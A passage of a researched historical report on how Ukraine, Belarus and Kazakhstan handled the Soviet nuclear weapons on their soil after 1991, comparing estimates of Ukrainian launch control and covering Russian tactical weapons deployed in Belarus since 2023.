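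Once the warheads wore out, Ukraine would have needed new ones. It mined uranium at Zhovti Vody and had fifteen power reactors, but it could not enrich uranium, extract plutonium from used fuel or manufacture warheads. There are unconfirmed reports that warhead designs reached the Pivdenne design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk in late 1991, as part of a missile project that ended when the Soviet Union collapsed.

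In mid-1993 the National Space Agency of Ukraine studied what it would take to fill these gaps. Andrew Zhalko-Tytarenko, then the agency's deputy director, told Budjeryn that the agency considered three projects: a Ukrainian guidance and control system for the SS-24, a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium, and a factory for warheads. It judged all three possible, at a total cost of about $3 billion. The Foreign Ministry separately estimated that reprocessing the material from expired warheads would cost $400–500 million a year, though it is unclear whether that estimate included building the plant.

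The missiles would also have needed replacing. Kataev wrote that about 500 organisations contributed to a Soviet missile system and that only 15 to 20 per cent of them were in Ukraine. Pivdenmash could design and assemble a missile, but most of the suppliers were in Russia. War on the Rocks, an online security policy magazine, nevertheless describes Ukraine's know-how and industry as a more important asset than the missiles, whose controls remained in Moscow.

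### Comparing the estimates

Blair thought Ukraine might establish a missile deterrent within "several months" if it had already seized the missiles intact and Russia let the work go ahead. He did not expect either to happen easily, and he wrote that there was no political consensus in Ukraine for trying.

Senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the codes. They were particularly worried about the 500 air-launched cruise missiles and the nuclear bombs. The magazine's report, which must date from before the Rada ratified START in November 1993, wrongly concluded that little doubt seemed to remain that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power.

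Sinovets and Budjeryn estimate that Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to acquire launch control, based on two 1993 studies by Martin DeWing and William Kincade. Euromaidan Press says complete operational control over the arsenal would have taken 12 to 18 months, a figure it attributes to unnamed "Western analysts" who may be DeWing and Kincade. It puts the cost at nearly $2 billion.

Kataev made a different estimate, of how long Ukraine would need to manufacture a new missile for its existing silos without outside help. He thought this would take at least 10 to 15 years and $2–3 billion in the Ukrainian economy of 1994, and that a fully mobilised country with an economy like Germany's could theoretically do it in four or five years. He stressed that he was "only talking about the missile itself".

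| Estimate | Source and date | Task | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several months | Blair, summer 1993 | Turning seized missiles into a deterrent against Moscow | Russia acquiesces |
| 6 to 12 months | Russian officers in TIME, before November 1993 | Breaking the codes, chiefly on bomber weapons | Ukraine is making an all-out effort |
| 6 to 18 months | DeWing and Kincade, 1993, cited by Sinovets and Budjeryn | Acquiring launch control | Ukraine can pay for it |
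| 12 to 18 months | Unnamed analysts in Euromaidan Press | Control of the whole arsenal | Ukraine can pay for it |
| 10 to 15 years | Kataev, September 1994 | Manufacturing a new missile | Ukraine works alone, in its economy of 1994 |

These estimates could all be roughly right, because Ukraine might have been able to fire some weapons within a year and still have needed more than a decade to build a missile. The estimates in months don't account for maintaining the warheads, and Kataev's estimate doesn't account for the locks.

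Some of the estimates also suited the people who made them. Russian officers who wanted Western governments to pressure Ukraine had reason to describe the danger as close. Kataev was advising Russian leaders to stop asking for the warheads and wait, advice that made sense only if Ukraine could do little in the meantime. Blair had less obvious reason to slant his figure, but his estimate is also the most heavily qualified.

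### Surviving Russia's reaction

Blair made his assessment "assuming Russia acquiesces", but Russia's acquiescence was the hardest part of the problem. He warned that the dispute could become volatile if Ukraine moved to take full control and Russia resisted by force. Russia would probably have found out about such a move quickly, because some officers in the missile units had still not sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1993 and Moscow's communication lines ran into the silos where the work would have taken place.

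Trying to take control of the weapons would have given Russia a reason to attack before Ukraine was able to retaliate. Ukraine had no early-warning system, and its missiles sat in fixed silos that the Soviet military had built and mapped. Sinovets and Budjeryn write that Ukraine would have had to restructure its forces considerably to make them more likely to survive an attack.

American officials disagreed about whether Russia would fight. Greg Thielmann, who led strategic forces analysis in the State Department's intelligence bureau, described the debate in an interview published by ADST, an American diplomatic oral-history association. He said his colleagues had considered several scenarios of war between Russia and Ukraine and found most of them unrealistic, partly because so many Russians lived in Ukraine. He said some Defense Department analysts took these scenarios more seriously.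 Thielmann also believed that the Ukrainians had "some real choices" about keeping weapons.

Russia could have tried to stop a takeover without going to war, starting by cutting off gas. Ukraine bought Russian oil and gas, and it depended on Russia for reactor fuel for the nuclear power stations that supplied about 30 per cent of its energy. *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* (Bogden 2023) quotes a September 1993 note in which Graham Allison, an assistant secretary of defense, and a colleague warned that Kravchuk "will be forced out" if Russia cut off oil and gas. A takeover would also have cost Ukraine Western aid while its economy was collapsing.

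To avoid the confrontation, Blair proposed that Ukraine, Russia and the United States each remove the warheads from missiles due for elimination and store them on their own territory, with inspectors from all three countries watching the sites. In Ukraine this would have covered every nuclear weapon. Ukraine would have lost any quick route to launch control but gained a physical means of stopping Russia from using the weapons in Ukraine, which the Minsk agreement had promised but not provided. The governments chose instead to move the warheads in Ukraine to Russia.

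### The warnings about warhead safety

In November 1993 the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, said that poorly maintained warheads in Ukraine could cause a catastrophe "greater than Chernobyl" and that they could be stored there safely for only another 24 months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*, he made the remarks as he left for talks in Odesa and urged Ukraine to start handing over the weapons on 1 January.

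Kozyrev had a motive to exaggerate, but there was other evidence of trouble. Alexander Konovalov, a military specialist at a Moscow research institute, told the newspaper that the danger came from "the absence of maintenance". Faulty warheads, which had once gone straight back to Russia, were reportedly piling up in storage sites not equipped to hold them for long. In September 1993 the temperature in a warehouse at Pervomaysk rose so high that Kuchma, then prime minister, asked Russia to send an emergency team. Kuchma wanted to keep the SS-24s for a time, so he is unlikely to have asked just to support the Russian case.

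Blair also passed on a Russian military official's report that radiation at one site had reached 40 rads an hour. American planners expected soldiers in a nuclear war to receive at least 70 rads an hour, but only for brief periods. The 40-rad figure is weaker evidence than the incident at Pervomaysk because it came from a Russian official.

The comparison with Chernobyl is much less convincing. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that ageing tritium made a warhead less powerful but did not in itself make it dangerous. Americium buildup mainly threatened the people who handled the warheads. Neither the newspaper nor Kataev described any way a stored warhead could contaminate as large an area as the burning reactor did. The last strategic warheads left Ukraine about seven months after Kozyrev's 24 months ran out, without the disaster he had predicted, though many of the others had left before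 the 24 months ended.

Kataev's memorandum also shows how useful the warnings were to Russia. He advised the Russian government to give Ukraine a list of its warheads with the date after which Russia would refuse to take each one, and to explain the environmental danger to Ukrainian leaders. He predicted that Ukraine would then eventually beg Russia to take the warheads and would have to pay for the transfer. He appears to have believed in the danger and also seen it as a means of pressure.

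Accounts also conflict over who stopped the servicing. TIME reported that Ukraine no longer let Russian engineers carry out routine maintenance on the missiles. The Los Angeles Times reported that Russia had ended its programme in early 1992, when Ukraine began suggesting it might keep the warheads, and that Moscow believed replacing the tritium would breach the NPT. Both may be partly right, since each government could block the work and was using it as a bargaining tool.

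### Tolubko and the Foreign Ministry

General Tolubko, a member of the Rada who had once commanded the missile division at Pervomaysk, was the one open advocate of a nuclear deterrent. In April 1992 he told the Rada that its promise of non-nuclear status had been "romantic and premature" and that the 46 SS-24s would be enough to "deter any aggressor". Later that year he argued in a series of articles that a nuclear force would cost less than modernising a large conventional army.

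In July 1993 Tolubko sent Ukraine's leaders a memorandum proposing that the country declare itself a nuclear state and keep the SS-24s. Budjeryn writes that Tolubko considered this possible only in close cooperation with Russia, because Ukraine had neither the time nor the money for its own programme. He wanted the two countries to operate the weapons jointly to protect Ukraine from the fate of "Grenada, Yugoslavia, and Iraq", which implied that the country to deter was the United States.

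The SS-24's range was better suited to this plan than to deterring Russia, but few Ukrainian politicians feared an American attack. The Foreign Ministry rejected the plan within weeks because joint operation would require an alliance with Russia, and it later opposed Gromov's offer for the same reason. Although Tolubko was the most prominent advocate of a Ukrainian deterrent, he was not proposing independent launch control. Sinovets and Budjeryn suspect that he mainly wanted to save the missile troops and the defence industry.

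In an analysis dated 3 February 1993, the ministry had already set out the case against keeping the weapons. It listed a few benefits: membership of the "nuclear club", the rank of third-largest nuclear power, the ability to negotiate from a "position of strength" and, last, deterrence, described as "certain internal guarantees" of national security. Among the disadvantages, it said Ukraine would violate the non-proliferation regime, set a precedent for other countries close to having nuclear weapons, and become a target of nuclear deterrence by Russia, the United States and others.

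The ministry's diplomats favoured disarmament and probably gave deterrence less weight than a general would have, but their warnings of isolation and sanctions were realistic. They also understood that a break with Russia and the West could ruin the civilian nuclear industry, which needed Russian fuel.

Other leaders valued the weapons without wanting to fire them. In October 1993 Kravchuk said that Ukraine needed to keep the 46 SS-24s but would take them off alert and remove their launch codes. After becoming president in 1994, Kuchma spoke of keeping them with conventional warheads. Ian Brzezinski, an American who advised the Rada in 1993 and 1994, told a visiting delegation that Ukrainians believed the United States would step in to stop a Russian invasion as long as Ukraine had nuclear weapons. If the weapons' presence was enough to bring in the Americans, Ukraine did not need launch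 control, which would help explain why so few politicians asked for it.

### Mearsheimer and Miller

Mearsheimer, an American international relations scholar at the University of Chicago, made the best-known argument for a Ukrainian deterrent in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), published in Foreign Affairs. He argued that relations between Russia and Ukraine would probably get worse, that Ukraine could not build an army strong enough to stop a Russian invasion, and that no Western state would promise to defend it. He concluded that nuclear weapons were Ukraine's only reliable protection.

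Mearsheimer tested whether such a force could survive a surprise attack. He assumed that Russia would destroy every bomber and 90 per cent of the 176 ICBMs, which leaves 18 missiles:

- 13 SS-19s with 6 warheads each: 78 warheads
- 5 SS-24s with 10 warheads each: 50 warheads
- Total: 128 warheads

If only a tenth of these reached Russian cities, the 13 explosions would still leave Russia "devastated". He considered this assumption cautious because the most thorough Cold War study of such attacks had found that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy 79 per cent of American ICBMs.

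The range problem weakens this calculation only a little, because a tenth of the 78 warheads left without the SS-24s is about eight, which would still be a catastrophe for Russia. A more serious problem is that Mearsheimer counted warheads that would survive, and in 1993 Ukraine could not launch any of them. He argued that even before Ukraine's force was ready, Russia could never be sure that a few weapons would not explode on its cities, so it would not dare to attack. That uncertainty might have restrained a cautious Russian government, but it might also have persuaded a frightened one to strike before Ukraine was ready.

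Mearsheimer also answered the objection that a nuclear Ukraine would encourage other countries to seek nuclear weapons. He argued that states seek them because they feel insecure, and that Poland and Germany would feel safer with a nuclear Ukraine than with a Russian army in Ukraine. He accepted that the NPT would be weakened but thought that preventing a war between Russia and Ukraine mattered more. He also accepted that deterrence could fail and called reliance on it a "Faustian bargain", but he preferred it to a reasonable chance of a large conventional war.

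Steven Miller of Harvard wrote the rebuttal, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, in the same issue of Foreign Affairs. He reduced the argument for Ukrainian nuclear weapons to two claims: that they would promote peace in an unstable region, and that they would give Ukraine an ultimate guarantee of its security. He disagreed with the conclusion but acknowledged that the claims were not trivial.

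Both claims are about a Ukraine that already has a reliable force, so much depends on how it would get one. Mearsheimer wanted Ukraine to develop its capability "gradually and quietly" while the United States stayed on good terms with both sides. This would have been very difficult while Russia still ran the launch system and supplied the maintenance. But he was right about the long-term danger from Russia, as the invasions of 2014 and 2022 showed.

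Mearsheimer wrongly predicted that Ukraine was "going to be a nuclear power" whatever the West did. Less than a year later, Kravchuk agreed to give up every warhead. Mearsheimer's case did appeal to members of the Rada. After an organisation gave them translations of his article and Miller's, they asked for 70 more copies of his and none of Miller's.

### Would the weapons have protected Ukraine?

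The argument revived after Russia's invasions. Bogden, who drew on archives in the United States, Britain, Germany and the United Nations, disputes the common view that Ukraine could not have operated the weapons and would have gained little from them. His evidence includes:

- **Woolsey's memorandum:** James Woolsey, later President Clinton's first CIA director, wrote during the 1992 campaign that Ukraine had a military-industrial complex "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state".
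- **Shevardnadze's advice:** In April 1993 Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister who then led Georgia, told Kravchuk that keeping even one nuclear missile would safeguard Ukraine's independence.
- **Gompert's memorandum:** In March 1992 David Gompert of the National Security Council staff recorded the view of some officials that a small Ukrainian deterrent might usefully check Russia. Gompert himself rejected it.

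These documents show that informed people took a nuclear Ukraine seriously, but they do not establish whether it could have launched the weapons. Woolsey was describing Ukraine's industry, and Shevardnadze was judging how Russian leaders would react if Ukraine somehow kept a missile. Bogden concludes only that Ukraine "may very well have had the means" to operate an arsenal.

Budjeryn largely agrees with him about the technology. She and Sinovets conclude that Ukraine had far more capacity than most people assume, and more to start with than India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which built nuclear weapons. They mainly argue that few Ukrainian leaders sought a deterrent. They found little discussion of how nuclear threats might prevent a war. When Kravchuk did discuss the subject, in December 1992, he considered what carrying out such a threat would mean and concluded that all nuclear weapons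 should be destroyed.

This reading has some weaknesses. Sinovets and Budjeryn acknowledge that many of the relevant files are still secret, and politicians who gave up the weapons have reason to say they never wanted them. *Proliferation and Nonproliferation in Ukraine*, an American study, describes both the public and the elite as increasingly inclined to keep the weapons during 1993. Bogden cites a poll from that year in which 45.3 per cent of Ukrainians preferred nuclear status and 35 per cent preferred disarmament. Sinovets and Budjeryn, by contrast, give 33 per cent in 1994 as the highest support for nuclear status before 2014.

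But leaders could want to keep the weapons without wanting to control their launch, and most of the evidence from the government fits Budjeryn's account. Ukraine was retiring the missiles that could reach Moscow, and nobody asked the General Staff to plan a takeover. Bogden himself writes that what Ukraine wanted all along was "Not nuclear weapons, but the security those weapons provide". He and Budjeryn disagree more about whether the United States should have pressed Ukraine so hard than about what Ukraine's leaders wanted.

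Clinton now regrets his part in this. He said in 2023 that Ukrainians do not believe Russia would have "pulled this stunt" if they still had their weapons. They may be right if Ukraine had a working nuclear force, since Russia would have risked losing its cities. But such a force would probably have deterred a march on Kyiv better than the seizure of Crimea. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* describes how Russian troops in Crimea quickly cut off Ukrainian command and control while Russia held a major exercise of its nuclear forces. A Ukrainian president would have had to threaten nuclear war over a limited operation while communications were already failing.

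The warheads of 1991 could not have provided this protection because, by Kataev's figures, they would all have passed their service lives years before 2014. To have a deterrent by then, Ukraine would have had to get past the locks, avoid a Russian attack while doing so, and build a warhead industry during the 1990s, probably under sanctions. A poor country can build nuclear weapons if its leaders want them enough, as Pakistan and North Korea did, but neither had to begin with missiles that a nuclear-armed neighbour could still launch.

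## Belarus and Kazakhstan

In December 1991 Belarus and Kazakhstan, like Ukraine, had strategic missiles on their territory, but only Moscow could launch them. Belarus treated the missiles as Russia's and agreed to give them up without preconditions. Kazakhstan asked for a share in controlling its missiles and then for recognition as a nuclear state. It dropped both demands in May 1992, within days of joining a Russian-led alliance.

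### Belarus gives up its claim

Belarus campaigned against nuclear weapons before and after independence. In October 1990 its foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, proposed a "nuclear-free belt" in central Europe at the United Nations. A year later he described a zone from the Baltic to the Black Sea, and in January 1992 he wanted to add Scandinavia. Budjeryn recounts that Belarus made these proposals alongside appeals for help with the consequences of Chernobyl. Shushkevich, the speaker of parliament, thought Belarusians were still living with the traumas of the Second World War, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Chernobyl, and that keeping nuclear weapons would prolong their recovery.

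In January 1992 the deputy foreign minister, Uladzimir Syan'ko, told an American delegation that Belarus expected to take part in all decisions about the nuclear weapons on its territory until they were dismantled. The defence minister, Pavel Kazlousky, thought Belarus should wait before transferring them and get a "sensible, civilized, political deal" from the West in return. But Budjeryn finds that Kazlousky wanted to preserve a common military space with Russia, not to create a Belarusian deterrent.

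Few Belarusian politicians saw Russia as a threat. The nationalists who did had won only 10 per cent of the seats in parliament in 1990, while the opposition in Ukraine had won about a quarter. The Communist majority drew little distinction between Belarus and Russia, which one deputy, Vasil Dalgalyeu, called "a single body". Belarus had also inherited far more military bases than a small country could easily pay for.

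On 20 July 1992 Belarus and Russia signed about twenty agreements, which transferred the three strategic missile divisions in Belarus, at Lida, Mozyr and Postavy, to Russian jurisdiction. They also set a two-year schedule for moving the missiles to Russia. Because Belarus accepted Russian jurisdiction, which Ukraine refused the following year, it never gained physical custody of its strategic weapons.

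The Belarusian parliament debated START and the NPT on 4 February 1993. Shushkevich told the deputies that Belarus could not use the weapons to defend itself because it did not control them. "We have nothing to do with these weapons," he said, adding that the situation was in a certain sense "a farce." Kravchanka argued that Belarus did not need to demand security guarantees, because as a non-nuclear state it would be in the care of the United Nations and the international community.

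Parliament approved both treaties, which made Belarus the first of the three states to vote to join the NPT. The few opponents came mainly from the old guard, who wanted Russian weapons to stay as protection and as a remnant of the Soviet Union. The nationalists focused their criticism on the military agreements with Russia, which they said violated Belarus's neutrality.

Shushkevich was right that Belarus could not deter anyone with missiles that another government would have to fire. Ukraine could not fire its missiles either, but it could delay their removal, and it used that to bargain for compensation. Belarus could probably have asked for more than it did.

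Belarus formally joined the NPT on 22 July 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1995). When Shushkevich visited Washington that month, the United States promised him $59 million from Cooperative Threat Reduction, its programme that paid for disarmament and nuclear security in the former Soviet Union. It offered the money as a reward after the vote. James Goodby, the American ambassador who negotiated the aid agreements, told Budjeryn that getting Belarus to disarm was like "kicking open an open door".

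### Lukashenka suspends the withdrawal

The withdrawal took longer than the two years agreed in 1992. In 1994 Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency on a promise of closer political and military ties with Russia. By July 1995 Russia had removed 63 of the 81 missiles. During a visit to the missile troops at Lida that month, Lukashenka suspended the withdrawal of the other 18. He said his predecessors had made a political mistake by sending the weapons away, and that the remaining missiles should stay because Belarus and Russia would soon unite.

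Lukashenka wanted Russia to keep its missiles in Belarus and did not claim them for his own country. The Russian government wanted them back. Grachev, the Russian defence minister, came to Minsk in December 1995 to settle the matter and promised closer defence cooperation. After a further delay the transfers resumed, and the last missiles left in November 1996. Budjeryn concludes that Lukashenka briefly used the weapons to seek a deeper security commitment from Russia.

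Lukashenka could do this even though the missiles and their crews were under Russian jurisdiction, because Russia still had to move them across Belarusian territory. Kravchuk had held up the removal of tactical weapons from Ukraine in the same way in 1992. A host government could therefore delay a removal without full physical custody of the weapons, as long as Russia was unwilling to use force against it.

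### Nazarbaev asks for dual control

Kazakhstan initially demanded more. At a news conference with Baker on 16 September 1991, Nazarbaev said that Kazakhstan would not renounce the nuclear weapons on its territory and that no single state should control them. According to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, he thought Russia and Kazakhstan should decide whether to use them.

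Nazarbaev distrusted Yeltsin's growing power after the August coup attempt. In November he said that Kazakhstan did not seek to be a nuclear power but would not become a "nuclear hostage" if Russia declared itself the union's sole military successor. He proposed dual control, under which Moscow and Almaty would both have to agree before anyone used the weapons.

Dual control could have meant either a promise by the two presidents to decide together or a physical key for each government. The promise would have given Kazakhstan a share of launch authority, and a key would also have given it negative control, the ability to block a launch. Nazarbaev got the promise in the Minsk agreement, but Kazakhstan, like Ukraine, never got a key.

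### The "temporary nuclear state"

Nazarbaev also asked for Kazakhstan to be recognized as a nuclear state. In January 1992, a month after privately assuring Baker that Kazakhstan would join the NPT, he told Dumas, the French foreign minister, that it would join as one. That spring, Kazakh officials narrowed the claim, saying that Kazakhstan was a temporary nuclear state, entitled to nuclear status until it had disarmed.

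Kazakh officials based their claim to nuclear-weapon-state status on the NPT's rule that such a state must have exploded a device before 1967. The Soviet Union had tested weapons at Semipalatinsk since 1949, and Nazarbaev said that Kazakhstan had also helped develop and manufacture weapon components. In a memorandum of 9 April 1992, the Foreign Ministry added that the Soviet Union had deployed nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan long before 1967 and that Kazakhstan was one of its successors. The ministry called the status temporary because Kazakhstan intended to become a nuclear-free zone. In the meantime, it expected the status to give the country influence alongside the leading powers.

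Nazarbaev also pointed to the Almaty agreement of December 1991, in which Belarus and Ukraine, but not Kazakhstan, promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. He told a Russian newspaper that under this agreement Russia and Kazakhstan kept their nuclear weapons, but it gave Kazakhstan no right to keep them.

The location of the tests was the weakest part of Kazakhstan's argument. Before 1967 Britain had tested nuclear weapons in Australia and France in Algeria, but neither Australia nor Algeria became a nuclear-weapon state. Kazakhstan could reply that it was a successor of the country that had carried out the tests, but by then other governments had accepted Russia as the Soviet Union's replacement in the NPT. If every successor could have claimed the same status, the treaty would have had more than five nuclear-weapon states, which it was meant to prevent.

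The NPT also does not allow a state to hold "temporary" nuclear status. On 16 April 1992 Baker told Nazarbaev by telephone that there was no "third way".

Kazakhstan also had little prospect of turning legal status into a working nuclear force. It had uranium mines and a factory that made reactor fuel, but it could not enrich uranium, extract plutonium or build missiles. Its SS-18s were aimed at the United States, which Nazarbaev wanted as an investor. He sometimes mentioned that Kazakhstan lay between two nuclear powers, Russia and China, but Budjeryn finds it unclear whom a Kazakh deterrent would have been meant to deter.

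Another obstacle was that most officers in Kazakhstan were Slavs, especially in the missile and bomber units, and the new government could not rely on their loyalty. If Nazarbaev had ordered the officers to keep the SS-18s against Moscow's wishes, many might have refused.

Budjeryn suggests several reasons why Nazarbaev made the claim anyway. He may have wanted to postpone the decision, and he needed something to bargain with before visiting Washington in May. He also knew that the United States would pay more attention to Kazakhstan's economic and political problems while the missiles were there.

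### The turn in May 1992

On 15 May 1992 Kazakhstan, Russia and several other former Soviet republics signed a collective security treaty in Tashkent. Nazarbaev, the main force behind the treaty, wrote to Bush the next day that it had changed Kazakhstan's security situation and that the country would now join the NPT as a non-nuclear state.

Nazarbayev still hoped that the United States would promise immediate assistance if anyone used or threatened force against Kazakhstan, and that the missiles would stay there under Russian control. He took an officer of the Russian General Staff to Washington to help answer technical questions. Budjeryn notes that keeping the missiles in Kazakhstan would not have violated the NPT, since the United States also stationed nuclear weapons on its allies' territory under its own control.

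The Bush administration refused both requests. It offered only the assurances it gave every non-nuclear member of the NPT, and it wanted all Soviet nuclear weapons in Russia while there was still a good chance of getting them there. Kazakhstan's connections with the Islamic world made American officials more anxious. Its government denied press reports that it had sold nuclear components to Iran, though Nazarbaev later wrote that visitors from Iran and "some Arab states" had shown interest in the missiles in early 1992.

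Nazarbaev had a strong economic reason to give way. He had also come to Washington to sign a deal with the American oil company Chevron, which planned to invest $50 billion over 40 years in the Tengiz field by the Caspian Sea. On 19 May he signed a letter promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan within seven years. The United States attached this letter to the Lisbon Protocol, the agreement of 23 May that made Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties to START.

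The Tashkent treaty probably made it easier for Nazarbaev to agree to the missiles' removal, but it was not enough on its own. He still wanted them to stay after signing it, and agreed to their removal only after the Americans had refused his requests. But the treaty helped him answer critics at home, where nationalists protested outside parliament. He told Kazakhs that Russia's nuclear protection under the treaty was their best guarantee. His government also released secret documents on the effects of the tests at Semipalatinsk.

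### Removal and Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan's parliament ratified START on 2 July 1992, before any other signatory, but waited another seventeen months to vote on the NPT. The government wanted to be sure Kazakhstan would receive any concessions Ukraine obtained. Parliament approved accession on 13 December 1993, with one vote against, and Kazakhstan formally joined on 14 February 1994. Russia had removed the last warheads by 1995.

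Besides the warheads, Kazakhstan had a dangerous stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which can be used to make weapons. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in the north-east, held about half a tonne, enough for about twenty bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's usual measure of 25 kilograms each. Kazakhstan and the United States removed this material in a secret operation called **Project Sapphire**, and American aircraft flew it out in November 1994.

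Launch authority and codes were irrelevant to this uranium. A thief who stole an SS-18 warhead would still have had to get past its locks, but anyone with the uranium and enough technical skill could have started making a bomb. Physical custody, which Kazakhstan had at Ulba, therefore mattered much more there than at the missile silos.

### Why the three states chose differently

| | Ukraine | Belarus | Kazakhstan |
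|---|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | Many leaders feared Russia | Leaders saw Russia as a partner | Uneasy between Russia and China, but allied with Russia |
| Domestic politics | Assertive parliament | Communist majority close to Moscow | President who dominated politics |
| Officers' loyalty | Gradually moved to Kyiv | Missile divisions under Russian jurisdiction from July 1992 | Mostly Slavic officers of doubtful loyalty |
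| Industry | Missile factory and guidance firms | Heavy-vehicle works, but no missile or warhead production | Uranium and reactor fuel, but no missile production |
| Main demands | Ownership, compensation and guarantees | None before the NPT vote | Shared control, nuclear status and an American guarantee |
| Joined the NPT | December 1994 | July 1993 | February 1994 |

In all three states, only Moscow could launch the weapons, so launch control cannot explain these differences. Industry explains only part of them. Ukraine's factories made its hints about keeping missiles more credible, but Kazakhstan bargained much harder than Belarus even though neither could build missiles.

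Attitudes to Russia fit the pattern better. Ukrainian leaders feared that Russia might use the missile troops to keep a hold on their country, so they disputed ownership and jurisdiction. Most Belarusian leaders had no such fear and were glad to let Russia take over the cost. Nazarbaev wanted to be Russia's ally but not its subordinate, which fits his demand for shared control.

Domestic politics affected how long each government could hold out. Nazarbaev could reverse his position during one trip to Washington, whereas Kravchuk had to persuade a parliament that attached its own conditions. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered, because there are only three countries and several of the factors point the same way.

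### Russian weapons return to Belarus

In 2023 Russia announced that it would again station nuclear weapons in Belarus, this time tactical ones. The Belarusian opposition news site Charter97 reported that Putin said in March that Russia would deploy the weapons but not transfer them to Belarus. He compared the plan to American practice in Europe and promised to finish a storage site by 1 July. The two defence ministers signed the documents in May, according to Babel's *Belarus has begun joint exercises with Russia*, and Lukashenka said in June that the first weapons were arriving.

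Under this arrangement, Belarus hosts Russian weapons while remaining a non-nuclear member of the NPT, much as Nazarbaev proposed for Kazakhstan in 1992. The arrangement is also close to what Lukashenka wanted in 1995.

The equipment is well documented. Russia has supplied Belarus with launchers for Iskander short-range missiles, which can be nuclear or conventional, and Belarus has Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, used satellite images to follow work at a depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus. Since the spring of 2023 builders have added several layers of fencing, checkpoints, a communications antenna and what appear to be mounts for air defences. They have also been building a rail station there, and Russia usually moves nuclear weapons by rail.

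It is much less certain that any warheads are there:

- **Lukashenka's claims:** In December 2024 he said that sceptics had not noticed the warheads arriving, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). In October 2025 he said Belarus had exchanged its weapons for newer ones from Russia.
- **American intelligence:** In July 2023 the US Defense Intelligence Agency saw "no reason to doubt" Putin's claims about sending weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Charter97.
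- **Other Western officials:** Some later told Foreign Policy magazine that the deployment had happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* points out that they may have meant the launchers.
- **NATO:** In June 2026 an unnamed senior official said that Belarus had the infrastructure but no warheads, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *В НАТО ответили, есть ли российское ядерное оружие на территории Беларуси* (2026).

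The public evidence does not confirm that warheads are in Belarus. In May 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) described the storage site as only nearing completion, almost three years after Putin's deadline. If Lukashenka is telling the truth, the warheads must have spent some of that time in an unfinished depot or somewhere else. Russia may instead plan to bring them in during a crisis, which would fit both the building work and the NATO official's statement.

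A joint exercise in May 2026 did not settle the question. Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, said that Russian and Belarusian units had received nuclear munitions. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Russia's Defence Ministry had delivered warheads to field storage sites across Belarus, although the ministry's statement may have referred to Russian missile brigades. Video showed a Russian convoy meeting a Belarusian Iskander unit and handing over a warhead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) concludes that the warheads were probably mock-ups, though it allows that Russia may not have shown everything.

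### Who could order their use

Russia says it will keep physical custody of the warheads until a crisis. Lieutenant General Igor Kolesnikov, who commands the 12th Main Directorate, has said that his troops will hold the warheads until ordered to release them to Belarusian units. The directorate also looked after the Soviet warheads in Belarus before 1991.

Russia also keeps launch authority. Putin has made clear that Moscow controls the weapons' use, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Belarus begins nuclear weapons drills with Russia*. Kristensen and colleagues report that analysts believe only three Russian officials have nuclear briefcases (Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff) and that one of the other two must co-sign Putin's order.

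Belarusian officials describe the arrangement differently. iSANS's *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2*, a study of official statements, found that Lukashenka had repeatedly promised that any decision to use the weapons would be joint. But in December 2024 his Security Council secretary, Aliaksandr Valfovich, said that each president had his own "red button" and that only the Belarusian president could use the weapons in Belarus. In August 2025 Lukashenka told Time magazine that he had signed a decree on how to use the weapons and that the targets had been chosen.

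Lukashenka and Valfovich cannot both be right. If Valfovich is right, Russia has given a non-nuclear state control of nuclear weapons, which the NPT forbids. No public evidence supports this, and it contradicts what Putin has said. Lukashenka's decree may bind Belarusian troops, but it cannot make Russian custodians release a warhead.

Putin has publicly accepted one Belarusian claim, about the Oreshnik, a newer missile with a longer range than the Iskander. He said in December 2024 that the Oreshniks in Belarus would belong to Russia's missile forces but that Belarusian leaders would determine their targets. iSANS sees this as a way to create uncertainty and spread responsibility for a strike. Even if Putin meant it, choosing targets in advance would not give Belarus the authority to launch. Russia announced in December 2025 that the Oreshnik had entered service in Belarus, according to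 ABC News' *Belarus launches joint drills with Russia to practice nuclear weapons use* (2026), but the Foreign Policy Research Institute still described its deployment there as a future plan in July 2026.

Belarus has some power to refuse a launch because its own soldiers operate the Iskander launchers. They practised launching tactical nuclear weapons in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. If Minsk ordered them not to fire, Russia could not easily use those launchers, so Belarus has negative control over them. It had no such power over the SS-25s, which had Russian crews. Russia could still attack the same targets from its own territory.

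This could change in a crisis, when Russia would hand the warheads to Belarusian crews, giving them physical custody of a nuclear-armed missile. It is not publicly known whether locks would stop them from firing it without Moscow's order.

Hosting the weapons also ties Belarus more closely to Russia's nuclear plans. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Belarus. Lukashenka presents this as protection, but iSANS warns that the weapons could make Belarus a target for a first strike in a wider war.

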